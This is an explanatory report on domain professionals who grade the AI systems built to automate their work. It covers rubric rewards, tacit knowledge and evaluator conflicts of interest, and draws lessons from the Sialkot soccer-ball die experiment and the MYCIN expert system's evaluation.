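# Domain workers as evaluators of the AI systems built to automate their jobs

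## Why AI developers ask professionals to judge AI work

AI developers and employers often ask domain workers to judge an AI system's work. Domain workers are people who do, or until recently did, the job that the system's makers want it to perform. For example, accountants grade a model's accounts, and doctors grade its medical advice. The practice goes back to the 1970s, when programmers questioned specialists to build advice-giving software, and it has spread since language models began to produce finished office documents. The workers' judgments may be inaccurate because they could lose work to the system they evaluate. Asking them may also be unfair, because their answers can help to improve that system.

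For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons of human and AI work from professionals in 44 occupations. In one task, an accountant reads a request for a profit-and-loss report on a music tour, goes through the source files, and opens two unlabelled versions of the report, one made by another professional and one by an AI model. The accountant ranks them or calls a tie, and writes down the reasons. The average comparison took over an hour.

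There are cheaper ways to judge AI work than asking professionals, such as using a language model. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much economic value AI yields per unit of energy, reused the music-tour task and had a language model compare the AI's work with the human's. The model and human experts agreed on whether the AI's work at least matched the human's in 23 of the 32 comparisons they both judged, which leaves a developer to decide which judgment to trust in the other nine.

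### Work that a program can check

For some tasks, a developer doesn't need a human judge. An automatic test can check in a fraction of a second whether a program sorts a list correctly. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how such tests drive reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training program steers it towards the attempts that earned higher rewards. In mathematics and coding, a scoring function or a set of test cases can determine the reward. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* draws the general conclusion that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

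No automatic test can establish whether a legal memo is sound. A memo can cite real cases in the right format and still advise the client to sue the wrong party. A care plan can list every drug correctly but fail to account for a patient who lives alone and can't manage the stairs. Someone who knows the work has to catch these errors, and their judgment of its quality will usually be a matter of degree.

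The degrees matter for a mathematical reason, which Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, set out for the investment company Vanguard. In the training method they used, the model makes a group of G attempts at one problem, and each attempt receives an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

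Training strengthens whatever led to attempts that score above their group's average and weakens whatever led to those that score below it. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt passes, because all the scores are the same. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is 43 per cent for a hard problem with p = 0.1 and eight attempts. A graded reward avoids this when it gives different scores to near misses and hopeless answers. In the Vanguard experiment, scores differed within 44 per cent of groups under a graded reward, against 6.5 per cent under pass-or-fail.

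### What evaluators do

Domain workers mostly do one of three jobs for a developer, and each has its own product.

In pairwise comparison, the accountant's task above, the evaluator says which of two pieces of work is better or calls a tie. If professionals prefer the model's version or call a tie in 40 of 100 comparisons, the model's score, called its win-or-tie rate, is 40 per cent. This is easy for evaluators because they can choose without knowing exactly why. For the same reason, the score alone gives the developer little idea of what to fix, so evaluators often have to write down their reasons as well.

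A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring a piece of work. The expert rubrics in *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of AI on professional tasks, contain 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task. Some domain workers write rubrics, and others apply them. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) describes contractors who use detailed rubrics to grade a model's financial memos and legal briefs for Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals for AI training.

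Once the rubric exists, an automated grader (an AI model that scores work in place of a human) can apply it thousands of times, and the rubric becomes a training signal. In one version that Gunjal and colleagues tested, the reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all criteria. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer that meets two essential criteria and an optional one, but misses an important one, would earn 2.3 ÷ 3.0, or about 0.77. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) covers further work in which expert-written criteria serve as the reward where no program can check the answer.

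Experts may do only a small share of this work. Bansal and colleagues wanted to train a model to reword users' questions so that a search engine finds the right document. Specialists graded about 100 rewordings from 0 to 2 and explained each grade in terms of whether the rewording kept the meaning, kept the names and numbers, made the question more specific, and was well formed. The researchers turned those explanations into four weighted criteria, checked an automated grader against held-back expert judgments, and then used it to supply rewards throughout training. The trained model found the right documents up to 6 per cent more often than models trained on pass-or-fail rewards. The experiment used a public set of general-knowledge questions, so it is weaker evidence about financial documents, where specialists' knowledge should matter more.

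Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its faults before or during use. A nurse might describe a dangerous drug combination in a patient's vague words to see whether the model catches it. The resulting list of faults can lead directly to repairs, but it is a poor guide to how often the faults would occur in ordinary use, because the evaluator went looking for them.

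### Tacit knowledge, and judging as a separate skill

The usual reason given for not having specialists simply write down everything they know once is that some of it is tacit knowledge, know-how that a person uses in practice but cannot fully put into words. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People recognise a face, for example, without being able to say how. In 2014 the economist David Autor used the name "Polanyi's paradox" for the obstacle this creates for automation, since a programmer cannot write down rules that nobody can state.

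Evaluation partly gets around the obstacle. An experienced accountant may see at once that one report is better, and that verdict reflects the accountant's knowledge even if they never work out why. This may partly explain why AI companies want more than textbook knowledge, as Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) also try to learn the reasons behind the verdicts. They show specialists real AI outputs instead of asking for general principles, then ask which details the specialists noticed and what would have changed their verdict. This is a form of elicitation, the general term for drawing knowledge out of an expert.

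In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's preferences is missed by stated criteria in seven fields. They took real choices, such as which papers won prizes and which proposed code changes a project accepted, and tried to predict them in three ways: from checks that a program can run, from those checks plus criteria that can be stated in words, and with a model that also trained directly on the texts. The gap between the last two predictions is the part that stated criteria miss. Peer review and creative writing had the largest gaps. Software also had a gap, of 8 to 28 per cent depending on the task, which suggests that code isn't fully checkable. Even when tests show that code runs, a person still decides whether the project should accept it. Spangher and colleagues don't go so far as to call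 the gap tacit knowledge, because ruling out several other explanations, as they did, doesn't show that this one is right.

Their result also bears on whether to use comparisons or a rubric. The more weight they put on stated criteria in a model of people's preferences, the more of the unstated preferences the model lost. A developer who replaces comparisons with a rubric may therefore get a clearer signal about a narrower set of preferences. Patwardhan and colleagues used comparisons but left out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, so graders never saw some of the most tacit work.

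Knowing how to do a job is also different from knowing how to judge it. A good surgeon can be a bad examiner if they mark down every technique but their own. Goldfarb and colleagues treat knowledge of the field as necessary but insufficient, and give candidates practice cases, some deliberately ambiguous, before admitting them to a panel. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that people who design hard tests for AI need a working understanding of the system as well as deep knowledge of the field. Even teachers, whose job includes judging work, vary in how well they do it. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) cites studies in which markers differed substantially from one another, and from their own earlier marks, despite detailed criteria. It adds that experienced teachers may apply unwritten criteria before or alongside the official ones.

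The two skills probably still strengthen each other. If people learn to judge by doing, they may lose some of their judgement once a machine does the work.

### Two conflicts of interest

An evaluator, however skilled, may want a particular result. A displacement conflict is an evaluator's interest in giving or withholding a judgment to protect their job or pay. It can be expected to lower the grades they give AI work. An accountant who guesses which of two reports the model wrote can favor the other one, and a rubric writer can give the most weight to whatever AI does badly.

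A worker's silence about faults is harder to interpret. A worker whose job is threatened has a reason to report a serious fault, since the report may delay the system's release, but also a reason to keep quiet, since the developer cannot repair a fault that nobody mentions. Keeping quiet leaves the current score unchanged or inflates it, but slows work on the next version. A generous grade from such a worker therefore does not prove that the worker was candid.

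A payment conflict is the evaluator's interest in pleasing whoever pays for the evaluation. If the payer hopes to publish a good score, that interest should push grades up. But a developer buying training data wants to hear about faults, so a contractor hoping for the next assignment may report trivial ones to look thorough. The direction of the bias depends on what the payer wants, or what the evaluator thinks the payer wants.

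Pay can also make people hurry, especially when they are paid by the item, and careless grading makes weak systems look better and strong ones look worse, even if no grader is dishonest. Suppose that graders who never call ties decide a share h of their comparisons by what amounts to a coin flip. A model that would win a share w of comparisons under careful grading will then appear to win (1 − h)w + h/2. If a fifth of verdicts are made this way, a model that should win 30 per cent of comparisons scores 34, and one that should win 70 per cent scores 66.

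Blinding, which means hiding from the evaluator whether a person or a machine produced the work, should weaken the displacement conflict in a comparison. It does not keep evaluators from rushing, and it does not apply to red-teaming, where the evaluator knows the target is a machine.

The same person can face both conflicts. Angelo mentions Katie Williams, a Mercor contractor with a background in news and social-media marketing, who rates AI-generated videos and has joked with friends about training AI to take her job. Nothing suggests that her ratings are inaccurate, but she has one reason to rate the videos too low and another to rate them too high, and the two don't necessarily cancel out. Someone who has already lost their old job has less to protect and may depend heavily on the contract. When a manager asks an employee for an opinion on a new tool, the employer is also the one paying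 for the evaluation, so praising the tool may be the safest way for the employee to keep their job, even though the tool threatens it.

### The main positions

One view is that only practitioners can see the faults that matter. When an AI gives medical advice, Goldfarb and colleagues argue, a novice may react to its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it recognises an urgent case and whether its confidence fits the evidence. In their trial on AI news reporting, automated graders that they had calibrated to expert judgement agreed with experts better than uncalibrated models did on every measure of source quality. They work with Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, so they have a stake in the findings. They also concede that expert intuition can be trusted only where the work has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback, and that simple mechanical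 rules have often beaten clinicians' unstructured judgement.

Gunjal and colleagues trained models on different kinds of rubric and tested them on clinical conversations. Models trained on human-written rubrics scored 34.8 per cent. Those trained on AI-written rubrics scored 35.9 per cent when the AI had a reference answer to work from and 32.0 per cent when it did not. Expert knowledge seems to have helped, but a good reference answer may have been enough to supply it.

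Others would reply that practitioners have too much at stake to be believed, however much they see. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, just as a firm cannot audit its own accounts, and the same reasoning seems to apply to practitioners. A radiologist whose job depends on the verdict is no more independent than the company selling the software. Even when graders are honest, nobody can correct for their self-interest without knowing how far it has moved their grades. But a better judge is hard to find. Laypeople miss faults, and automated graders have their own biases. *Xpertbench* warns that a model marking against AI-written criteria may reward work that resembles its own training data. Critics therefore have to show that practitioners' bias is larger than that of the alternatives, or at least harder to control.

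Another objection, which would stand even if every grade were accurate, is that nobody should ask practitioners to help automate their own work without their consent, proper pay or a say in the outcome. In the Vanguard method, about 100 expert judgements went into a grader that could then work without the experts. A one-off fee may not be proper pay when the buyer can reuse the judgement indefinitely. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a reporter who had worked for Meta compared AI to a car and the humans behind it to its fuel. Consent also means less for an employee whose manager assigns the grading than for a freelancer who applied for it.

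This objection has answers too. Many contractors choose the work and want the money, and if one professional refuses, the task may only go to another. Patients and clients also have an interest in someone competent finding the faults first. Even people who share the objection can disagree about how much say evaluators should have over how their judgements are used, or over whether to automate the work at all.

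## Soccer-ball cutters who misreported a new tool

Researchers can rarely catch workers misreporting a tool, because they would have to know the tool's real value. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) knew it because they had invented the tool, a piece of shaped metal. They gave it to soccer-ball makers in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that produces about 30 million balls a year, and tracked which firms used it. The factory owners had the same problem as an AI developer, because the people best placed to judge the tool stood to lose if it was adopted.

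### The die and the piece rate

A standard ball has 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones. To make them, a cutter places a die (a metal tool like a pastry cutter) on a sheet of artificial leather and brings a hydraulic press down on it. Hexagons fit together without gaps, so they waste only about 8 per cent of a sheet. Pentagons leave gaps, and with the usual die even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24 per cent. The researchers first paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, without success. Then one of them noticed a better cutting pattern in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory, and worked with an architect to design a die that packs the pentagons more tightly. This raised the number of pentagons a sheet could yield from about 250 to 272.

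The die lowered the material cost of each pentagon by 6.76 per cent at the median firm. Pentagons use about a third of the material, and material makes up a little under half the cost of a ball, so the total cost fell by about 1 per cent, a useful saving in an industry with profit margins of about 8 per cent. The median firm could save $413 a month and recover the cost of switching in 43 days.

None of this went to the cutters. Of the 85 firms that answered the first survey, 79 paid their cutters a piece rate, a fixed sum per ball, which rewards speed but not saving material. The new die has to be placed more carefully, and in later tests cutters took between 2 minutes 25 seconds and 3 minutes 3 seconds to cut a sheet with it, compared with the usual 2 minutes 15 seconds. If pentagons take up a third of cutting time, a slowdown of about a quarter means roughly 8 per cent more cutting time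 per ball for the same pay. The cutters also could not know in advance how long the slowdown would last.

An owner could have cheaply paid cutters for any extra time the new die required, because their wages were only about half a per cent of total costs. Even if the die had doubled the time spent on pentagons, the extra pay would have used up only about 15 per cent of the saving.

### Fifteen months, then a bonus

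In May 2012 the researchers gave the die, a blueprint and a half-hour demonstration to 35 randomly chosen firms. They expected these firms to adopt it quickly and had planned to study how it spread to others. By August 2013 only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls, the threshold for adoption. Meanwhile, one large firm outside the group had bought 32 of the dies. Unusually for Sialkot, it paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus.

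When the researchers asked 18 of the firms why they weren't using the die, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to work with it. A field report from one factory describes a cutter who went further and misreported the die's yield. The owner told the survey team that the die gave only two to four extra pentagons a sheet, too few to bother with. While the owner was out of the room, the cutter got 279 pentagons from a sheet and told the team he could get 10 to 12 extra. When the owner came in and asked him how many, the cutter replied, "Only 2 to 4 extra panels." The owner had him cut another sheet, saw him get 275, and later adopted the die.

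That visit was part of a second experiment, which began in September 2013. The researchers randomly split the 31 recipients still in business into groups of 15 and 16. They reminded both groups about the die and offered another demonstration. At each firm in the group of 15, they also explained the workers' incentives to the owner. They then offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings each, for showing the owner that they could work competently with the new die. The cutter had to cut 272 pentagons from one sheet in three minutes.

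Each group contained 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. In the bonus group, eight of these firms accepted the offer, and five adopted the die within six months. In the other group, no firm adopted it in the first six months, and one did in the next six. Across all the firms in the experiment, the offer raised the chance of adoption by an estimated 32 percentage points at first and 27 points about a year later.

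With so few firms, standard significance tests can be unreliable, so Atkin and colleagues also calculated the effect for each of the nearly 26 million ways the draw could have divided the firms. No division gave a larger short-run effect than the actual one. The later result is weaker. About 6 per cent of divisions gave a more extreme effect on the main measure of adoption, and about 12 per cent did so on a stricter measure that counted only survey answers.

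### Why an owner would listen to a biased cutter

Owners seem to have listened to their cutters, which is odd because they presumably know that a cutter has reasons to criticize the die. Ten owners said they had consulted their head cutter. All three whose cutter recommended the die adopted it, and four of the six whose cutter advised against it did not.

The researchers explain this with a cheap-talk model, in which someone with private information can say anything at no cost and the listener has to decide what to make of it. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2016) set it out in full in the online appendix to *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*. The owner first fixes a piece rate, b. A new tool arrives, and the cutter learns what it is like but the owner does not. The cutter says something about it, the owner decides whether to adopt it, and the cutter then chooses how hard to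 work. Output is the tool's speed s times the cutter's effort e, and effort costs the cutter e²/2, so he ends up with bse − e²/2. His best choice is e = bs, which gives

cutter's payoff = b²s²/2

Material cost appears nowhere in this formula. As long as the piece rate stays the same, the cutter wants faster tools and doesn't care what they save. The model allows for three kinds of tool:

| New tool | Good for the owner? | Cutter's report under a fixed piece rate | Cutter's report if pay rises with the saving |
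|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, saves no material | No | "Bad" | "Bad" |
| Slower, saves material (the new die) | Yes | "Bad" | "Good" |
| Faster, saves no material | Yes | "Good" | "Good" |

Under a fixed piece rate, the owner can learn from the cutter's report only whether the tool is fast. Suppose the owner initially sees a 60 per cent chance that the tool is useless, a 20 per cent chance that it is slow but saves material, and a 20 per cent chance that it is fast. If the cutter says "bad", the owner can rule out only the fast tool. The chance that the tool is slow but saves material rises to 20 ÷ 80, or 25 per cent, and the owner still turns it down. The model assumes an owner sceptical enough to refuse the tool without any advice. Listening to the cutter is still sensible because it lets the owner adopt fast tools and avoid useless ones, although the owner will miss tools like the die.

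In this model, the cutter can't always be honest, because if the owner believed every report, a cutter who had seen a slow but useful tool would gain by calling it useless. The owner isn't deceived, though, since the owner knows that "bad" covers both kinds of slow tool. Atkin and colleagues point this out and use "misinformation" only for what happened in the factories, where cutters made the die sound ineffective.

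### Pay that depends on what the tool is worth

The cutter's report changes if he shares in the saving. In the model, the owner can promise a higher piece rate if the tool turns out to lower material costs. The most profitable raise is half the material saving on each unit, which under the model's assumptions is enough to make the cutter prefer the slow but useful tool. A single payment can do the same. With a piece rate of 1, an old speed of 10 and a new speed of 8, the cutter's payoff falls from 50 to 32, so either a bonus of more than 18 or a piece rate above 1.25 would make him prefer the new tool.

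The owner has to make the promise believable, which may be costly. Doing so is worthwhile only if the chance that the tool is useful, multiplied by the extra profit it would bring, exceeds that cost. An owner who expects little from new tools therefore has little reason to pay for honest reports about them. When the researchers asked 18 owners why they hadn't offered an incentive, the most common answer, given by six, was that workers would then expect extra pay for other tasks. Three said they hadn't thought of it. Of 14 head cutters, 11 said it wasn't their place to suggest changes to the payment scheme.

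The bonus in the experiment rewarded a result that the owner could see. A bonus for praising the die would have replaced one bias with another, the payment conflict. The bonus did not make every cutter truthful. One cutter said "only 2 to 4" when he had yet to receive most of his bonus, and his cutting showed that this was false. Some of the effect may therefore have come from getting owners to watch a test, or from warning them about their workers' incentives, which the researchers did only in the bonus group. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of the money.

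### The ratchet effect

Piece-rate workers have long hidden information from their employers. Atkin and colleagues trace the research on this to Frederick Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management", who wrote about it in the 1890s, and to later studies by Stanley Mathewson (1931) and Donald Roy (1952). This work mostly concerned workers who concealed how fast they could work or improvements they had discovered. They feared what economists now call the ratchet effect. If a worker shows that 120 pieces a day are possible where 100 was normal, the firm may cut the rate per piece, and the worker will then have to work harder for the same money.

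*Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes* (Gibbons, 1987) showed that no pay scheme will stop a worker from holding back if the firm can see neither the worker's effort nor what the worker knows, and neither side can commit to its future behaviour. *Output restriction and the ratchet effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2018) found strong evidence of workers holding back in an experiment where people did a real task for piece-rate pay. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) also found this in an experiment, but the effect nearly vanished when the researchers introduced competition in the labour market.

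A firm can also promise never to change the piece rate, so that workers keep what they gain from a faster method. Lorne Carmichael and Bentley MacLeod (2000) studied when firms will do this and discussed the American manufacturer Lincoln Electric. But a fixed rate gives workers no reason to welcome a tool that saves material and slows them down. In an early draft of the Sialkot study, Atkin et al. (2014) suggest that the city's owners ran into this problem. The last big change in cutting there, a die introduced in 1994 that cut two pentagons at once, had made the work faster, so a fixed rate suited it well. Of 24 owners, 23 remembered no resistance to it from cutters, and all 14 who could recall how quickly they had adopted it said within six months. The owners were recalling events from two decades earlier, but their answers fit the model and are evidence against the idea that the cutters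 simply disliked anything new.

### Rival explanations

The second experiment put about $320 into each participating firm, including $50 for the owner's overheads. Atkin and colleagues argue that this was too little for help with switching costs to explain the rise in adoption. If observable costs alone had held firms back, most owners must have been discounting the future at rates far above the 9 to 25 per cent a year they said they paid on loans. If large hidden costs had held them back, $320 should have persuaded very few to adopt. The researchers estimated what those hidden costs would have to be and simulated the effect of the subsidy. It raised adoption by 1 to 10 percentage points, compared with the 32 they observed, unless they assumed that owners saw only a 1 per cent chance that the die worked as described, in which case the increase was still only 24 points.

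The offer probably did more than draw attention to the die, since the comparison group got the same reminder and none of its firms adopted the die in the next six months. The money may also have persuaded owners that the researchers believed in their invention. Atkin and colleagues think this is unlikely because they had already visited repeatedly and spent far more than $320 per firm on surveys, but they concede that it is hard to rule out.

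### From dies to AI systems

The evidence comes from 31 firms in one city. There is less evidence that cutters made outright false statements, only one detailed field report supported by owners' recollections of what their cutters advised. Some cutters who called the die useless may have believed it. Survey experiments on sharing knowledge with AI are closer to the subject of this report, but the workers in Sialkot had their own wages at stake.

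The owners could also have measured the saving themselves by counting pentagons. The researchers had already done this count in front of them in 2012 with the firm's own cutter, and it never took more than three sheets to reach 272 pentagons per sheet. The case is still relevant to AI, because if a cutter could mislead an owner about something anyone can count, a lawyer could more easily mislead a developer about the quality of a memo.

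Professionals who grade AI work, however, probably have a weaker motive to misreport than the cutters did, unless they work for the company that is about to buy the system. A cutter's report could decide whether his own factory used the die, while a professional who is one of hundreds of graders can't expect one harsh grade to save the profession, even when the graders know which work is the AI's.

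The biggest difference is that the die did not replace anyone and, if anything, slightly increased the need for cutters. A worker who expects any version of a tool, good or bad, to take their job has the same reason to call every version bad. In the model, the owner then learns nothing from the report and ignores it. A bonus could still get the worker to report honestly, but it would have to exceed what the worker expects to lose, which could be years of income. Even in Sialkot, one cutter turned down the bonus of a month's pay because it was "not worth all the tensions in future".

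## Drawing out specialists' knowledge for expert systems

The cutter in Sialkot knew how many extra pentagons the die gave and told the factory's owner a lower number. Specialists can also describe their work poorly without meaning to mislead anyone, because they can't put everything they do into words. Programmers ran into this problem in the 1970s when they built expert systems, programs that use knowledge gathered from specialists to give advice in a narrow field. One of the best documented is MYCIN, which Stanford University researchers developed between about 1972 and 1978 to help doctors choose antibiotics.

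### How specialists supplied MYCIN's rules

Most of MYCIN's early medical knowledge came from Stanley Cohen, Stanford's chief of clinical pharmacology, and Stanton Axline, an infectious-disease physician. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter in the project's 1984 book, the team first considered storing medical facts in a linked network, but switched to if-then rules partly because Cohen and Axline could follow a chain of rules and criticise it.

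Edward Shortliffe, the medical student who wrote the program, described the work in *The melding of artificial intelligence and medicine*, a Stanford article from about 1986. The group met for an hour and a half each week. Axline brought a patient's chart, Cohen asked him questions about it while deciding on a treatment, and the programmers kept interrupting to find out why Cohen had asked. They wrote his answers down as rules, which Shortliffe programmed before the next meeting. The group then laughed at how the computer had handled the same case. Trying the rules on a different case exposed what Shortliffe called the "great simplifications" in the specialists' explanations.

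Under one rule, bacteria in a patient's blood are probably *Bacteroides* if they are rod-shaped, don't hold the Gram stain (a dye used to sort bacteria), grow without oxygen, and probably entered the body through the gut. *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the book, reproduces the session in which someone typed in this rule. The program prompted the user to rate the certainty of the conclusion from 1 to 10, and the user entered 9. The program then printed the rule back in its own format for approval.

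The 9 became a "certainty factor" of 0.9. Roughly, this number measures how far the evidence closes the gap between the specialist's earlier belief and complete certainty:

certainty factor ≈ (probability with the evidence − probability without it) ÷ (1 − probability without it)

A specialist who put the chance of *Bacteroides* at 20 per cent before seeing the evidence and 92 per cent afterwards should therefore answer 0.72 ÷ 0.80, or 0.9. In practice, the specialists' numbers also reflected how dangerous it would be to leave an infection untreated. According to the book's closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, separating likelihood from danger would have taken more precision than the specialists were willing or able to give. But small changes in the numbers made little difference to MYCIN's advice.

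The team settled into a cycle. A specialist proposed a rule, an engineer added it, and the engineer reran old cases to check that the change hadn't spoiled advice that used to be right. The specialist then tried new cases until something went wrong. Some of the missing knowledge was so basic that nobody would think to mention it in an interview. For instance, MYCIN would ask whether a male patient was pregnant until the programmers added a rule that men don't get pregnant.

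Some specialists could decide how strong a new MYCIN rule should be only after comparing it with similar ones, and some needed to understand how the program would use it. The engineers had expected them to write each rule without looking at the others. MYCIN eventually held about 450 rules and 1,000 other facts.

### The blinded evaluation

The team tested MYCIN's advice three times. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes the first two tests, in which specialists reviewed its advice on 15 patients with blood infections and approved about 75 per cent of it. The specialists knew the advice came from a computer, and the team suspected they were judging it more strictly than they would have judged a colleague's. One complained that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is." That could be prejudice or a fair criticism of a program that had never seen the patient. The team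 also did not know what approval rate a good human specialist would get.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues dealt with both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN and to eight people at Stanford: five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

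Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, then graded the prescriptions. Each grader first wrote their own choice for the patient, then marked each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the graders did not know that a computer had produced any of them.

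| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable | Cases in which most graders accepted the drugs (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

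MYCIN came first, but the best faculty specialist scored 62.5 per cent, two ratings out of 80 behind. The study is therefore good evidence that MYCIN matched Stanford's specialists on these cases, but weak evidence that it beat them. Victor Yu had also supplied medical knowledge to the project, which makes the outside graders and the blinding more important.

The last column shows why the researchers needed graders. The hospital's doctors treated every treatable cause, but they did so by prescribing two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. Scoring only whether the drugs covered the infection would have rewarded over-prescribing.

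### How much the graders disagreed

*The Problem of Evaluation* reports that when two of the eight graders judged the same prescription, they agreed on whether it was acceptable only 59.1 per cent of the time. The graders accepted 53.5 per cent of prescriptions overall, and two people who each accepted that share at random would agree 0.535² + 0.465², or about 50.2 per cent, of the time. Correcting the inter-rater agreement for chance gives (0.591 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502), or about 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

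Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, analyzed the disagreement further and found no simple cause. It was spread across cases and prescribers. Differences in graders' leniency didn't account for it, and rival schools of thought explained little of it. Some graders also contradicted themselves. In 22 of the 800 ratings, they gave different verdicts on identical treatments for the same patient, and in another 15 they rejected a treatment identical to their own. Many of these inconsistencies may have arisen because the forms also listed doses, which graders were supposed to ignore when judging the choice of drug.

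Letsinger then used the ratings to score the graders' own prescriptions, and on average their fellow graders accepted about 70 per cent of them. The MYCIN team had originally wanted 90 per cent approval before letting doctors use the program, a standard that leading specialists would have failed. If the graders hadn't rated human prescriptions alongside the program's, the team could easily have mistaken ordinary disagreement among doctors for faults in the program.

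### Why MYCIN never entered routine use

Specialists rated MYCIN well, but hospitals did not adopt it. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives mostly practical reasons. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, one consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, even though studies had found frequent errors, so they had little reason to accept the inconvenience.

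Professional pride and legal responsibility probably mattered too, since doctors would have to answer for treatment a machine had suggested. But nothing in the team's account suggests that doctors blocked MYCIN to protect their jobs, and it never got far enough for them to do so. Development stopped in 1978, when Axline and Yu were leaving Stanford, money for adding medical knowledge was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to work on newer designs. Within five years, new antibiotics had made much of MYCIN's advice out of date.

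### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Expert systems were expensive partly because specialists had to keep supplying knowledge for as long as their field changed. Engineers called the slow work of transferring knowledge from people to a program the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". The phrase is often linked to Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found the field of expert systems. He and his colleagues had already encountered the problem in the 1960s while building DENDRAL, a program for identifying chemical compounds.

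Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a program's power comes mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from general methods of reasoning. If he was right, the supply of that knowledge limits what the program can do. He also thought that much of it was missing from textbooks because the expert was unable, rather than unwilling, to share it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." An engineer could uncover it by working through many specific problems with the expert.

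His own example shows the work could sometimes go quickly. PUFF, a program for interpreting lung tests, reused MYCIN's reasoning software with new rules. Engineers worked with a lung specialist to draw 55 rules from 100 cases. Gaps in the rules sometimes surprised the specialist and sometimes frustrated them. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses matched experts' diagnoses about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how exact a match the researchers required. The project took less than 50 hours of contact with the specialist and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. But interpreting a standard set of lung measurements is a narrow task, and the engineers already had most of the software.

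Systems that covered wider fields drew on specialists who disagreed or used different concepts. The MYCIN team never found a method for merging specialists' views, and their best solution was to put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent. The finished rules also left out much of the reasoning behind them. When the researchers tried to use the rules to teach medical students, they found that the rules were good enough for giving advice but not for explaining it, because a rule might jump from a symptom to a conclusion without the steps in between.

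### Methods of elicitation

Interviews are only one way to draw out specialists' knowledge. Psychologists and training researchers combine several methods in cognitive task analysis, the study of the thinking a job requires as well as its visible actions.

In a structured interview, the interviewer decides on the questions beforehand and takes the specialist through the job in order. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, guidance for assessing surgeons, divides an operation into steps. For each step, the interviewer asks for missing information, examples of good and bad performance, errors the surgeon has made or seen, and the skills required. The interviewer also asks which step matters most for the patient. The framework suggests that more than 15 specialists typically take part and the analysis takes three to six months. The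 questions make it harder to skip a step, but the answers still depend on what surgeons remember and can describe.

A think-aloud protocol relies less on memory. The specialist does a real or simulated task and says whatever comes to mind, while the researcher mostly just reminds them to keep talking. The researcher then transcribes the recording and sorts the remarks by type, such as noticing a symptom, forming a guess or ruling something out. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who helped establish the method in the 1980s, warned against asking people to explain themselves as they work, because this can change how they think. By that standard, the MYCIN programmers interrupted Cohen too much. The method works poorly for actions that are too quick or automatic to put into words.

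In the critical-incident interview, which the psychologist John Flanagan described in 1954, a specialist recalls one unusual event in which their skill made a difference. In later versions, the interviewer builds a timeline of the event, then goes back to each decision and asks what the specialist noticed, what else they considered, and what a beginner would have missed. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied firefighters, gives an example in *Sources of Power* (1998). A lieutenant had ordered his crew out of a house moments before the floor collapsed, and he attributed the decision to a sixth sense. When questioned, he recalled that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire, and that water had had little effect. The fire was in the basement. Such interviews can recover cues that the specialist had never connected, but a specialist who knows the outcome may also invent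 a neat reason for what they did.

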